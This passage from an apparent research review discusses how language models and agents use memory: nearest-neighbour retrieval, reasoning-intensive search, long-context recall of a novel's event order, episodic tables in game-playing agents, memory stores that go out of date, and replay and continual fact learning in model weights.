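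But this kind of memory cannot reverse facts. The sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" gives the store an entry that pairs the context "Plato taught" with the next word "Aristotle". To complete "Aristotle's teacher was", the system needs an entry with a similar context and "Plato" as the next word. The only entry from this sentence with "Plato" as the next word has the text before the sentence as its context. The store has the same one-way structure as the table with sixteen weights, and the model cannot reverse the sentence itself because it never reads it. Experiments with these models can therefore test whether a store of exact experiences makes up for weak learning in the weights, but they provide little evidence about whether it allows more flexible use of a fact.

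### Rare words in familiar grammar

The theory of complementary learning systems predicts that a store of episodes should matter most where slow learning has had few examples. Liu and Kim (2026) tested this on grammar in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*. A person who knows English can usually tell that "the falconer that the squires admire is tired" is right and "are tired" is wrong, even if they rarely encounter the words "falconer" and "squire". Language models are much less reliable when the words are rare.

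They used pairs of sentences like these, one grammatical and one not, and counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 0.50. The larger of their two models was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights. The smaller had 124 million weights and learned from 50 million words of child-directed speech, conversation, stories and subtitles, about as much as a young child hears. Each sentence drew on 16 neighbours with $\lambda = 0.25$. The larger model's accuracy was:

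| Construction | Rare words, model alone | Rare words, with retrieval | Frequent words, model alone | Frequent words, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb agreement | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Wh-questions | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Relative clauses | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Across the three constructions combined, retrieval added about 15 points for rare words and 2 for frequent ones. In the smaller model, it added 14 points for rare words, and the change for frequent words was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between rare and frequent words narrowed in every case but never closed. The most striking rise, from 0.41 to 0.70, started below chance. Without retrieval, the model chose the wrong sentence more often than the right one, perhaps because it made the verb agree with a nearer noun. Part of the gain may therefore come from offsetting this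 bias.

Liu and Kim also looked at what made a retrieved sentence useful. Searching with vectors that captured the meanings of words but not their arrangement was mostly no better than using no retrieval, and often worse. For sentences with rare words, random examples that contained the right construction did at least as well as the most similar examples that lacked it. The ordinary search often failed to find the right construction. In the smaller model, only 9 to 15 percent of the neighbours retrieved for relative-clause sentences contained a relative clause, compared with 70 percent or more in the larger one.

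For rare words, using 16 neighbours worked better than using 1 or 1,024 in every construction and both models, presumably because a single example is unreliable and a thousand include too many poor ones. The study covers three English constructions and two models of an old design. Liu and Kim present it as showing only that episodic retrieval could explain human robustness.

### Predicting the rare word itself

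An earlier study by Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, had suggested the opposite. They tested the claim that these models are good at rare words, which had rested mainly on selected examples. They also used GPT-2 XL, and they re-split a collection of Wikipedia articles so that the test part contained more rare tokens. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours on average gave the right token a lower probability than the model did by itself, so mixing the two makes the prediction worse.

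Their examples show how this happens:

| Next word | Times in store | Model alone | Neighbours | Mixture at $\lambda = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.518 | 0.137 | 0.423 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.247 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 0.447 |

A store can hold an exact record of a rare event and still often fail to find it. In one passage where the next word was "FreeBSD", an operating system, the three closest neighbours were followed by "the", "Perl" and "a". For tokens with fewer than ten entries, even 1,024 neighbours failed to include the right token more than half the time. Nishida and colleagues found several reasons for this. The stored vectors for a rare token lie far apart, vectors for other tokens surround them, and the compression that keeps the store to a manageable size distorts them more than it does the vectors for common tokens.

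Perplexity on the same test text nevertheless improved, from 17.30 to 15.68. The comparison by frequency used plain averages of probability. Raising a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.05 barely changes such an average but greatly reduces the loss. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures differ but expect them to show similar trends. Their result makes it unlikely that predictions of rare words typically improve, but occasional large improvements are still possible.

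The conflict with the grammar experiment is also smaller than it looks. The system has to find one of six entries among more than a hundred million to predict "FreeBSD", but it can use any stored sentence with the same structure to prefer "the falconer is" to "the falconer are". Retrieval seems to help a model more with applying a common pattern to unfamiliar words than with producing those words.

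### Recall without reasoning

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) asked whether better perplexity makes a model more useful. They added nearest-neighbour stores to three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested them on 22 datasets. One store held 610 million tokens of encyclopaedia articles, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Both stores improved the prediction of similar text and brought small gains on tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable.

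On tasks that needed reasoning, the models mostly did slightly worse with a store than without one. Llama 2's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 14.8 to 12.1 percent with the general store and to 13.5 percent with the textbooks. A question in another test listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asked for the number of instruments. Without a store, the model correctly answered 11. The retrieved neighbours were phrases from mathematics books that were followed by a number, such as "with a total completion time of", and they changed the answer to 10.

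The division between recall and reasoning is less clean than this suggests. Geng and colleagues count Natural Questions as a reasoning task, yet many of its questions only ask for a fact. When asked about the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered Tesco. Adding the retrieval store changed the answer to Asda, because the store contained the phrase "Supermarket giant Asda". The retrieved neighbours matched the phrasing, which several supermarket names would fit equally well. Across the whole set of questions, the general retrieval store made almost no difference.

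Geng and colleagues then put the test questions and their answers into the store, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. The score rose from 23.6 to 46.4 percent on Natural Questions and from 25.1 to 49.9 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions join facts from two articles. They conclude that poor search cannot be the whole problem.

The mixing formula may explain much of what remained. The neighbours' weight, $\lambda$, was at most 0.3. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.05, and the neighbours give the right one 0.6 and the wrong one 0. The right answer ends up with $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.16$, and the wrong one with 0.40. A model with the stored answer in its prompt would have had a much better chance of getting it right. The ceiling in this experiment is therefore specific to this way of using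 a memory and doesn't apply to systems that put the text in context.

### Similar and relevant

A system still has to find text before it can put it in context, and similarity search finds text that resembles the question. In an invented example from the two-hop experiments, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. A search for "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" should return the first fact, which contains Russ's name. The second fact shares no name with the question, so it resembles the question no more than any other statement about a birthplace does. The system can get round this by reading the first result and then searching for Hay.

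A second search does not help when the question is already simple and the difficulty lies in the stored text. *ImpliRet* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) includes questions such as "Who was in the UK?", for which the relevant document might mention only that Lenna was at Big Ben. Another question is which bag costs $1,600, when the document lists the Prada bag at $2,000 and describes the Gucci bag as 20 percent cheaper. A third type involves dates, such as a message from 13 October that mentions something that happened seven days earlier.

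Each search ran over 1,500 short conversations or forum posts, only one of which was relevant. A search scored 100 if the right document came first, 50 if it came third and 0 if it was outside the top ten. The best of six methods averaged 14.9, about what a method would score if it ranked the right document first in 15 percent of searches and outside the top ten in the rest. Simple keyword matching averaged 12.2, and a retriever trained specifically for questions that need reasoning averaged 13.6.

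A language model wrote these documents, and larger retrievers have appeared since, but the problem remains. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) tested newer search systems on mostly human writing, with questions about things a document shows without stating. It compared how well the systems find such documents with how well a reasoning model, GPT-5.2, recognises them when given them.

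The difference was largest for transcripts of hearings in the US Congress. Each of the 254 queries was a vague recollection of one exchange, with no names, dates or phrases from it, and the store held about 214,000 passages. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, the best-known commercial embedding model in the test, ranked the right passage in its top ten 7.9 percent of the time. An agent that searched four times, rewording its query after reading each set of results, did so 18.5 percent of the time. When the researchers made sure that the right passage was among several hundred candidates, GPT-5.2 ranked it in the top ten 95.7 percent of the time.

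Another task comes close to what a flexible memory would have to do. Given a mathematical problem, the system had to find problems on other topics that can be solved with the same technique. The agent scored 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean that relevant problems were ranked nearer the top. GPT-5.2 scored 0.33 when it ranked a pool that was sure to contain the relevant problems, and 0.47 when it could also see the solutions. A person stuck on a problem would want to remember exactly these earlier cases, but they resemble the new problem in their solutions, and the person does not yet have the solution to the new one.

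Rewording the query can also make retrieval worse. When the task was to find writing by the same author on a different subject, the score fell from 0.16 to 0.02 if GPT-5.2 rewrote the query first, probably because the rewrite kept the subject but lost the style.

These tests exaggerate the everyday problem, because the researchers deliberately removed shared wording and kept misleading documents in. In three of the five tasks, models from the GPT-5 series also helped decide which documents counted as relevant, which may favour a ranker from the same series. This possible bias doesn't affect the tasks on congressional passages and authors, where the right answers were known from the start, and those tasks show two of the widest gaps. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) lists similar tests in law, mathematics and chat histories, so more than one research group shares the concern.

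Part of the difficulty is that each document is represented by a single vector. If each vector were just one number, and three documents were at 1, 2 and 3, a positive query would give the highest inner product to the document at 3 and a negative query would give it to the document at 1. No query could put the middle document first. Vectors with more numbers allow more combinations of documents to be retrieved together, but a larger store also has more combinations that somebody might want. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, show that such limits arise with very simple queries in realistic settings. They found these limits even when they fitted the vectors directly to the test, without using any text.

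Taghavi and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the system would ideally work out what a document implies while building the index. If the store recorded that Lenna had been in the UK, the search would be easy. Tchuindjo and colleagues did something similar to build their test. For the mathematical problems, a model read every solution once and noted the technique, and the researchers then grouped the notes. This worked because they had already decided that technique was what mattered. In latent learning, by definition, the experience is stored before anyone has decided what matters.

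### Using what the search finds

Retrieved text can leave the model with anything from almost no work to most of the work:

| What the retrieved text holds | Example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The answer as the question needs it | "Plato taught Aristotle", for "Whom did Plato teach?" | Copy it |
| The fact stated the other way round | "Plato taught Aristotle", for "Who taught Aristotle?" | Reverse the relation |
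| Facts that imply the answer | The prices of the Prada and Gucci bags, for "Which bag costs $1,600?" | Calculate |
| A method from another subject | A proof on a different topic that uses the same technique | Adapt it |

Natural Questions largely tests whether a system can find an answer stated in a passage. In the comparison by Lewis and colleagues, a system that could only copy words out of a passage scored 41.5 percent, not far below the 44.5 percent their own system scored. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a memory lets a model reuse experience in new ways.

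The implied facts in *ImpliRet* are a better test of reuse, and Taghavi and colleagues also ran the benchmark with an oracle that always supplied the right document. They scored each reply by the percentage of words in the correct answer that it contained. With only the right document in the prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 92.7 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 88.1. When 29 similar documents were added, the scores fell to 55.5 and 22.9. Most of o4-mini's loss was on dates, where its score fell from 93 to 15 percent, while it still scored 76 percent on prices.

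Both models date from April 2025, so the exact figures are old. But as in the earlier oracle experiments, extra documents made the right one harder to use, so retrieving more documents is a poor substitute for a good search.

Small models may fail even the task in the second row of the table. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave GPT-2-style networks the sentence "The son of Michael is John" followed by "The father of John is". The networks got better at supplying "Michael" with more training data, but a design that also used internal states from earlier text improved about twice as fast. A network's design therefore affects how fast it learns to reverse a sentence in its prompt.

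### A novel in the context window

A system whose context window can hold a whole book might not need to search. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, examined how closely such a window resembles human memory for events. They recruited 97 people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the previous 30 days, showed them pairs of 50-word passages and asked which came first in the book. Two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, answered the same question with the full novel in their context.

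Accuracy rose with the distance between passages in much the same way for people and models. Both were close to guessing when the passages were near each other, and the models reached 70 percent or more for the most distant pairs. The smaller model did not differ significantly from the human readers at any distance, but the larger one was more accurate than the readers when the passages were 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

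A reader could work out the order from the plot, since a murder comes before its solution. To test whether the models did this, the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models did not need the plot. The result also makes it unlikely that they relied on having seen the novel in training.

The researchers then found inside the networks that one attention head, a single unit of the attention mechanism, carried a signal for position in the text that changed steadily as the model read the book. When one of the passages appeared again in the question, the head reproduced the signal's value from the first reading. Removing this signal lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 percent, to near chance, while strengthening it in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9 percent. Some theories of human memory propose a similar process, in which remembering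 an event brings back a sense of when it happened.

The matching curves are weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because almost any blurred record of position would make distant pairs easier. The interventions are much stronger evidence, but only about the models. It was impractical to have the 97 volunteers read a shuffled novel, so the experiment can't show whether people used a sense of time, the plot or both.

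The two kinds of memory also differ in what they keep. The readers had gone through the book over days and no longer had it in front of them, while the models had every word in context and could attend to all of it without loss. A text search would have answered every question. The models were still near chance on passages that were close together, which shows that having an experience in context does not make every fact about it available.

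The context also disappears when the session ends. For this reason, *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from both long context and retrieval. In the paper's sense, memory requires a system to decide what to save, when to correct it and what to delete. The systems given the Wikipedia passages and the novel made no such decisions, because the researchers chose all the text.

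## Agents that remember past episodes

An agent is a system that acts over many steps, for example by playing a game or operating a computer. Its memories come from its own activity, so the agent or its designers have to decide what to record and when a record is out of date. Researchers gave game-playing agents such memories years before language models could act as agents, and those simpler systems show most clearly how stored episodes are useful.

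### A table of past returns

In *Neural Episodic Control*, Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) built an agent for Atari video games that looks up what happened in similar past situations. They wanted to speed up reinforcement learning, which is slow partly because gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid catastrophic interference.

In their agent, a network turns the screen image into a list of numbers $h$, called a key. The agent keeps a separate table for each action, with up to 500,000 entries. Each entry pairs the key of a past screen with a return $Q_i$, which is roughly the total reward that followed when the agent took that action there. To calculate this return, the agent adds up the actual rewards over the next 100 steps and uses the tables to estimate the rest.

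To value an action now, it finds the 50 nearest keys in that action's table and averages their returns, giving closer keys more weight:

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_i w_i Q_i, \qquad w_i \propto \frac{1}{\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2 + \delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a small constant. Suppose there are only two neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 4, with returns of 10 and 50. Ignoring $\delta$, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the action is worth 18. The agent does this for every action and usually takes the one with the highest value.

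After acting, it adds the new experience to the table. If the same key is already there, it moves the stored return towards the new one:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{new}} - Q_i)$$

The step size $\alpha$ can be large because changing one entry does not change the others. One lucky move can therefore affect the agent's play almost immediately, while the network that produces the keys learns slowly.

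Pritzel and colleagues tested the agent on 57 games, with scores scaled so that 100 percent is human level. After 10 million frames, about 46 hours of play, its median score was 54.6 percent. The best agent without a lookup table, which used a method called Prioritised Replay, scored 22.4 percent. By 40 million frames, the Prioritised Replay agent was ahead, with a median of 89.0 percent to the first agent's 83.3 percent.

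Some of the early lead came from reward capping rather than memory. The rival methods had to cap every reward at 1 to keep training stable, so large and small rewards counted the same in games such as Ms. Pac-Man. But the agent with the tables also learned much faster on Pong and Boxing, where the cap makes no difference.

Each agent in this comparison was scored on the game it had trained on, so the scores show how quickly it learned that game, not whether it could generalise to a new one. Many of the situations were also repeats. *Neural Episodic Control* built on an earlier design, whose agents met exactly the same Atari states again between 10 and 60 percent of the time, according to *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016). The earlier design also worked in three-dimensional environments where states almost never recur, so it did not depend entirely on exact repeats.

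A more basic limit is that the table stores returns, not events. Suppose such an agent were in the Y-shaped maze of Spence and Lippitt, with food on the left, water on the right and a reward only for food. Its table would record a return of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right. If the experimenters then started rewarding water, the agent would still turn left, because its table has no record of the water. Thirsty rats mostly went to the water on their first run. To do the same, an agent has to keep some record of what it saw, including things that brought no reward at the time.

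### Held-out versions of a task

In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019) designed 13 memory tasks and held back some versions of each to test generalisation directly. In one task, the agent looked at coloured blocks in a room, went down a corridor and had to find which block was different in a second room. During training, gates in the corridor delayed the agent by 0 or 10 seconds, and the blocks came in five colours. In the held-out versions, the delay was 5 or 15 seconds and the colours were new.

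The agent had two kinds of memory. A recurrent network served as working memory, carrying a running summary from step to step. An episodic store kept snapshots of what the agent had seen and computed, and returned a weighted average of the closest ones. Adding the episodic store improved scores on nine tasks in training. In the held-out versions it improved scores on only six, both when sizes fell between those used in training and when they were larger. No design generalised fully on the harder tasks. In a task that required remembering first a digit and then its position, the agent with working memory alone beat all the others.

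The most encouraging result came from transitive inference, the task in which a person learns that A beats B and B beats C. For agents with a recurrent network, the memory store made little difference in training but helped noticeably with new colours and new chain lengths, so testing only on the training versions would have missed the benefit.

The store was wiped at the end of each episode, however, so the agent could only remember earlier parts of the same episode. The held-out versions also changed the size and look of a task but never its goal. The study therefore tests whether a learned way of using memory carries over to longer delays and new objects, but not whether an agent can use an old experience for a new purpose.

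### Learning to consult past games

Later agents could search records from many episodes and learned how to use them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to search a large sample of past runs for the agent. This network matched the current situation against what had led up to each stored moment, then returned a summary of what came next. It also recomputed the stored runs with the agent's current network, which avoids the stale internal states that may have limited the maze agents of Lampinen and colleagues.

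Goyal and colleagues found that an agent that could retrieve records of past runs learned faster and scored higher than one without retrieval, both on Atari and in three multi-task settings. In the multi-task settings, the records could include runs by other agents on other tasks. But Goyal and colleagues did not test whether retrieval helps an agent adapt to a task it has not trained for.

In *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022) chose the board game Go because exact repeats are rare. Even a small 9-by-9 board allows about $10^{38}$ games. Their store held about 50 million positions from games between expert programs, each with the moves that followed, the final board and the result. For each new position, the agent retrieved up to ten similar ones and fed them to its network as extra input. During training, it could not retrieve positions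 from the game it was learning from, because it would then have learned to rely too much on the store.

With retrieval, the agent predicted expert moves better and played better than a network without retrieval that had trained on the same games. Khandelwal and colleagues similarly found that a language model benefited from consulting text it had already trained on. When Humphreys and colleagues added games against the test opponent to the store, the agent's play improved with no further training, which is an advantage over storing knowledge in weights. The positions were new, but the goal was always to win at Go, so the stored moves and results were already relevant to the agent's task.

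### Logs, summaries and graphs

A language-model agent can keep its memories as text. The simplest store is a log of everything that happened, but many agents write summaries or break their history into separate facts. Small choices about format can matter a great deal. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that works on optimisation problems and maintains notes for later workers. On one problem, its digest kept the first line of each worker's report, which was always the same opening about verification, so the digest was useless until the agent noticed and switched to the line that described the change.

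*REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for remembering conversations and dated events. A language model reads each conversation and writes "gists", single sentences that describe one event with its participants, place and date. It converts phrases such as "last week" into calendar dates. It then extracts facts with a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches times to them where it can. The system links gists and facts in a graph and connects gists with similar meanings. It never overwrites anything, even when two entries contradict each other.

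To answer a question, a second process searches the graph in several steps. It can search by meaning or by keyword, look up everything connected to a gist or a person, restrict results to a range of dates, and sort or count them. One test question asked which pet Jolene had adopted more recently, Susie or Seraphim. Ordinary similarity search produced the answer Susie, based on an earlier mention. REMem found both adoptions, compared the dates and correctly answered Seraphim.

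Shu and colleagues ran four benchmarks with the same small language model, GPT-4.1-mini. The first two ask about conversations, and the other two about the order and timing of events:

| System | LoCoMo | REALTALK | Complex-TR | Test of Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the prompt | 76.7 | 65.1 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| Similarity search | 73.0 | 59.5 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Mem0, a store of extracted facts | 49.7 | 14.3 | 41.0 | not run |
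| REMem, one search | 77.5 | 65.3 | 82.6 | 72.5 |
| REMem, several searches | 76.2 | 63.7 | 89.6 | 93.1 |

The figures are percentages of answers judged correct. A language model judged the answers in the first three columns, and the last column counts exact matches. The model's judgements agreed with a person's on 93 of 100 sampled answers.

For remembering conversations, REMem did about as well as putting the whole history in the prompt, while using far less text per question. It had a large advantage on questions about time, but only when it could search repeatedly. With a single search, it did worse on Test of Time than the model given the full text. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra reasoning and from tools that sort dates. A better prompt for reasoning about time raised the score of plain similarity search on Complex-TR from 80.4 to 88.3, close to REMem's 89.6.

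Mem0's low scores are relevant to latent learning because tests of latent learning depend on details that earlier seemed unimportant. Shu and colleagues, who ran Mem0's open-source version, report that it extracted many statements but later discarded most of them, leaving few details.

### Recall, action and transfer

All four of those benchmarks test recall, since their questions are about what happened and when. An agent may recall a fact and still not act on it. In their survey of memory for language models, Han and colleagues say that one of the main questions to ask about any system is whether memory "causally improve[s] later behavior" or is only recalled.

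*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measured agents' actions. In one series of tasks, a customer and a support agent agree on a partial refund, and the customer says not to pay it yet. In a later session the agent has to issue the refund, but nothing in that session gives the amount. The agent succeeds only if it calls the right tool with the right value. Other tasks involved fixing computer systems and arranging meetings.

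Without memory, agents scored zero on tasks that needed a fact from an earlier session, because the researchers had made sure that the fact was available nowhere else. The same agents scored at least 0.83 without memory on tasks that needed no earlier fact, so they could use the tools well enough. With memory, they scored between 0.55 and 1.00 on tasks that needed a single earlier fact. When a customer-support task needed several facts, an agent with the complete transcripts of earlier sessions succeeded only 60 percent of the time, though the transcripts contained every fact it needed.

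This shows that agents can act on what they remember, but the agent without a memory store scored zero by design. It had no way to find the answer, so any working store would beat it. The customer had also all but said that the refund would matter later, whereas a rat gets no such cue about the water.

Comparisons on tasks that an agent could attempt without memory are harder to interpret. In one case from *RSIAgent* (2026), an agent rearranging a diagram scored 0.40 without memory and 0.80 with it, and the main difference was where one connecting line began. But the agent had built its memory by exploring the software and practising on that same task. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) is closer to ordinary work, because it gives coding agents tasks from real software projects along with relevant project history. On 150 of these tasks, agents solved 52 percent with a memory system called ChronoHybridMem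 and 50 percent with a store that used plain keyword search. The difference is three tasks, from one run of each system, so it gives no reason to prefer the more complicated design.

A test of transfer would look more like the maze experiments. Researchers would give the agent a new goal that depended on something it had passed earlier, then compare it with the same agent given no memories and with one given irrelevant memories. Lampinen and colleagues ran nearly this test in simulated mazes and found a partial benefit, but they chose the memories for the agent. The language-model agents described here searched for memories themselves, but they were not tested on this kind of change of goal.

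### When memories go out of date

A memory can be accurate when an agent stores it but wrong by the time the agent uses it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA*, using a simulation where an agent has to choose the tool that works for each kind of task. The researchers later changed which tools worked without telling the agent. In the phase when the old choices had fully reversed, an agent that kept every memory succeeded 21.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.9 percent for an agent with no memory.

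These figures come from 50 runs of 160 tasks in which a fixed program made the choices instead of a language model. The program follows its memories mechanically, so the result shows how the harm arises but not how large it would be for a real model. The figures also cover only the worst phase. Keeping everything worked well while the facts stayed the same. A version with real files and software gave almost the same scores, 20.3 and 29.8 percent, as expected, because the same program made the choices.

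Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when memory does harm. Let $\xi$ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated item, $\eta$ the chance that it then follows it, and $b$ the benefit of whatever correct memories it also retrieves. Memory is worse than none if

$$\xi\,\eta > b$$

If an agent retrieves an outdated item 80 percent of the time and follows it half of those times, its correct memories have to raise its success rate by more than 40 percentage points to compensate.

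Replacing old memories with new ones did not help in the simulation, because the system that did this recorded only successes. It kept trying the old tool and failing, so it had nothing new to record. The researchers' own system, TEPA, also counts failures and withdraws a memory after enough of them. It succeeded 95 percent of the time during the reversal, and most of its errors came in the first few attempts after the change.

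In another simulation, users changed their preferences. During the reversal, an agent that kept every memory scored 13.8 percent, while one with no memory scored 83.7 percent. Over the whole test, the best version of TEPA did no better than no memory. The current session already gave the agent most of what it needed, so an old profile could do little except mislead it.

Mishra and Mishra found a similar weakness with real language models. In their hardest tasks, a fact changed between sessions and the agent needed the latest value. The table gives the range of success rates over the three kinds of work for GPT-4.1-mini:

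| Memory | Success when the fact had changed |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts, in order | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| List of facts, overwritten when they change | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Similarity search | 0.35 to 0.70 |
| List of facts plus similarity search | 0.50 to 0.80 |

Similarity search returns both the old and new values, since they resemble the question equally, and doesn't show which is current. Adding this search to the list of facts brought back the outdated values that the list had removed. The search found the latest value in 55 of these tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true count of tasks where it did so may be somewhat higher, because the automatic check missed some values that the agent had reformatted. Each score seems to rest on about 20 tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. However, a later check with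 Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, gave the same pattern.

Better search alone would not solve this. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) examined a benchmark that always supplies the relevant records, as in the oracle experiments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and two language models acting as judges agreed that 16 of those failures came from using an outdated state. Human annotators tended to identify this cause less often. Even by the judges' count, it explained failures on only about 5 percent of all questions, so outdated records are a serious problem mainly where facts change a lot.

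### Correcting a store

Researchers have paid less attention to correcting agents' memories than to collecting them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, sorted 435 works on agents with lasting memory by the stages they dealt with, counting a work more than once if it covered several. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving memories and 200 with writing them, but only 66 dealt with forgetting and 27 with rollback, which means undoing decisions that a bad memory had influenced. The sample is incomplete, but Ding and colleagues searched especially hard for work on the neglected stages, so their method probably understates the imbalance. The imbalance is also shrinking, as the share of works that dealt with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 46 percent in 2026.

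*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that other recent surveys agree, and that they consider retrieval comparatively well understood. That may be true of finding text that resembles a question, but in tests by Tchuindjo and colleagues, search systems mostly missed relevant passages that shared no wording with the question.

Editing a store can also damage it. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method that retrieves the five closest stored facts whenever a new statement arrives and asks a language model whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. The model sometimes deleted facts about other people or things, even though the new statement did not affect those facts. A search could no longer find any version, old or new, of 13 percent of the facts tested. In another set-up, the model merged separate statements into long career histories. A second model answering from these histories was right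 61 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when a smaller model had written shorter entries.

Editing stored facts less often may be safer. *AtomMem* (2026) compared two rules for updating the same extracted facts. One rewrote a fact whenever new information about the same subject arrived, and made 959 rewrites. The other rewrote a fact only when the new information contradicted it. It made 301 rewrites and gave better answers on every type of question.

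An agent can also keep an outdated record without using it to answer questions about the present. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) does this by separating what a system stores from what it uses. When the researchers stopped filtering out outdated records, their system scored lower than any other version they compared. TEPA likewise moves withdrawn memories to an archive and can restore them if the world changes back. For latent learning this seems the better choice, because a customer's old address, though wrong for today's delivery, is still the right one for tracing a parcel sent last year.

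## Replay and consolidation: writing episodes into the weights

An agent with a memory store has to find the right memory each time it needs one, and something has to correct or remove outdated ones. A system can avoid the search by consolidating, which means training its weights on what it has stored. It can then answer without adding retrieved memories to its prompt. But each new round of training can damage what the system learned in earlier rounds, a problem engineers have worked on for more than thirty years.

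### Experience replay

Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992. The learner saves its experiences, each recording what it saw, what it did and what followed, and keeps training on old ones as new ones come in. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues built an Atari-playing agent that trained on random samples from its last million frames. It scored about 317 on Breakout with replay and about 10 without.

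The car park example shows why mixing old cases with new ones reduces forgetting. Correcting a 1-unit error in today's answer made yesterday's answer wrong by 0.8. If training stops there, the network has mostly forgotten yesterday's answer.

If training instead returns to yesterday and corrects that answer, today's answer moves off by only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The next correction to today leaves yesterday off by 0.512. After $n$ alternating steps the remaining error is

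$$0.8^n$$

which is about 0.01 after twenty steps. The network ends up relying mainly on the few features that differ between the two days, so both answers can be right at once. It could not have found those weights by training on today alone, because nothing would have penalised it for getting yesterday wrong.

### Keeping, storing and using

Work on consolidation often conflates three aims: keeping what a system already knew, storing a new fact well enough to repeat it, and using that fact in ways the training did not cover. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For instance, a network that learns nothing new will keep all its old knowledge.

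Replay mainly helps a system retain what it has already learned. Replaying "Plato taught Aristotle", however often and with whatever other sentences mixed in, only trains the system to get from Plato to Aristotle. To learn to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", it probably has to rehearse something other than the original sentence.

### Twenty facts, one at a time

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested all three aims without replay. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on twenty invented facts in sequence and never returned to an earlier one. One fact was "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They trained some models on a single repeated statement of each fact and others on 24 varied examples of it.

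The questions ranged from simple recall to combining the fact with other knowledge, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict grader accepted only the exact conclusion the question asked for. After the twentieth fact, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46 percent for models trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent, respectively.

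It would be natural to think that varied examples store a fact more firmly. To check, O'Neill and colleagues trained models on one fact and then on ten others, and varied the two stages separately. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact at the end:

| How the model learned the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements (%) | Ten later facts from varied examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
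| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the model retained a fact depended on how it learned later facts, while how it learned the original fact made no clear difference. Repeating one sentence seems to teach a model to produce that sentence whatever the question is. When models trained on repeated statements could no longer use a fact at all, 69 percent of their wrong answers about it contained something from a fact learned later.

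Those facts had not vanished completely. Training on a fact raises the probability that the model assigns to a plain statement of it. When the model later failed every question about the fact, a median of 69 percent of that rise remained. This suggests that the model had partly lost access to the fact rather than the fact itself. The evidence is indirect, however, because O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the answers could be recovered.

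Training for 24 steps on one sentence also changes the weights more than training for 24 steps on varied examples, so varied examples may do less damage partly because they move the weights less. Even with varied examples, accuracy on a general set of questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent after the model was trained on twenty facts.

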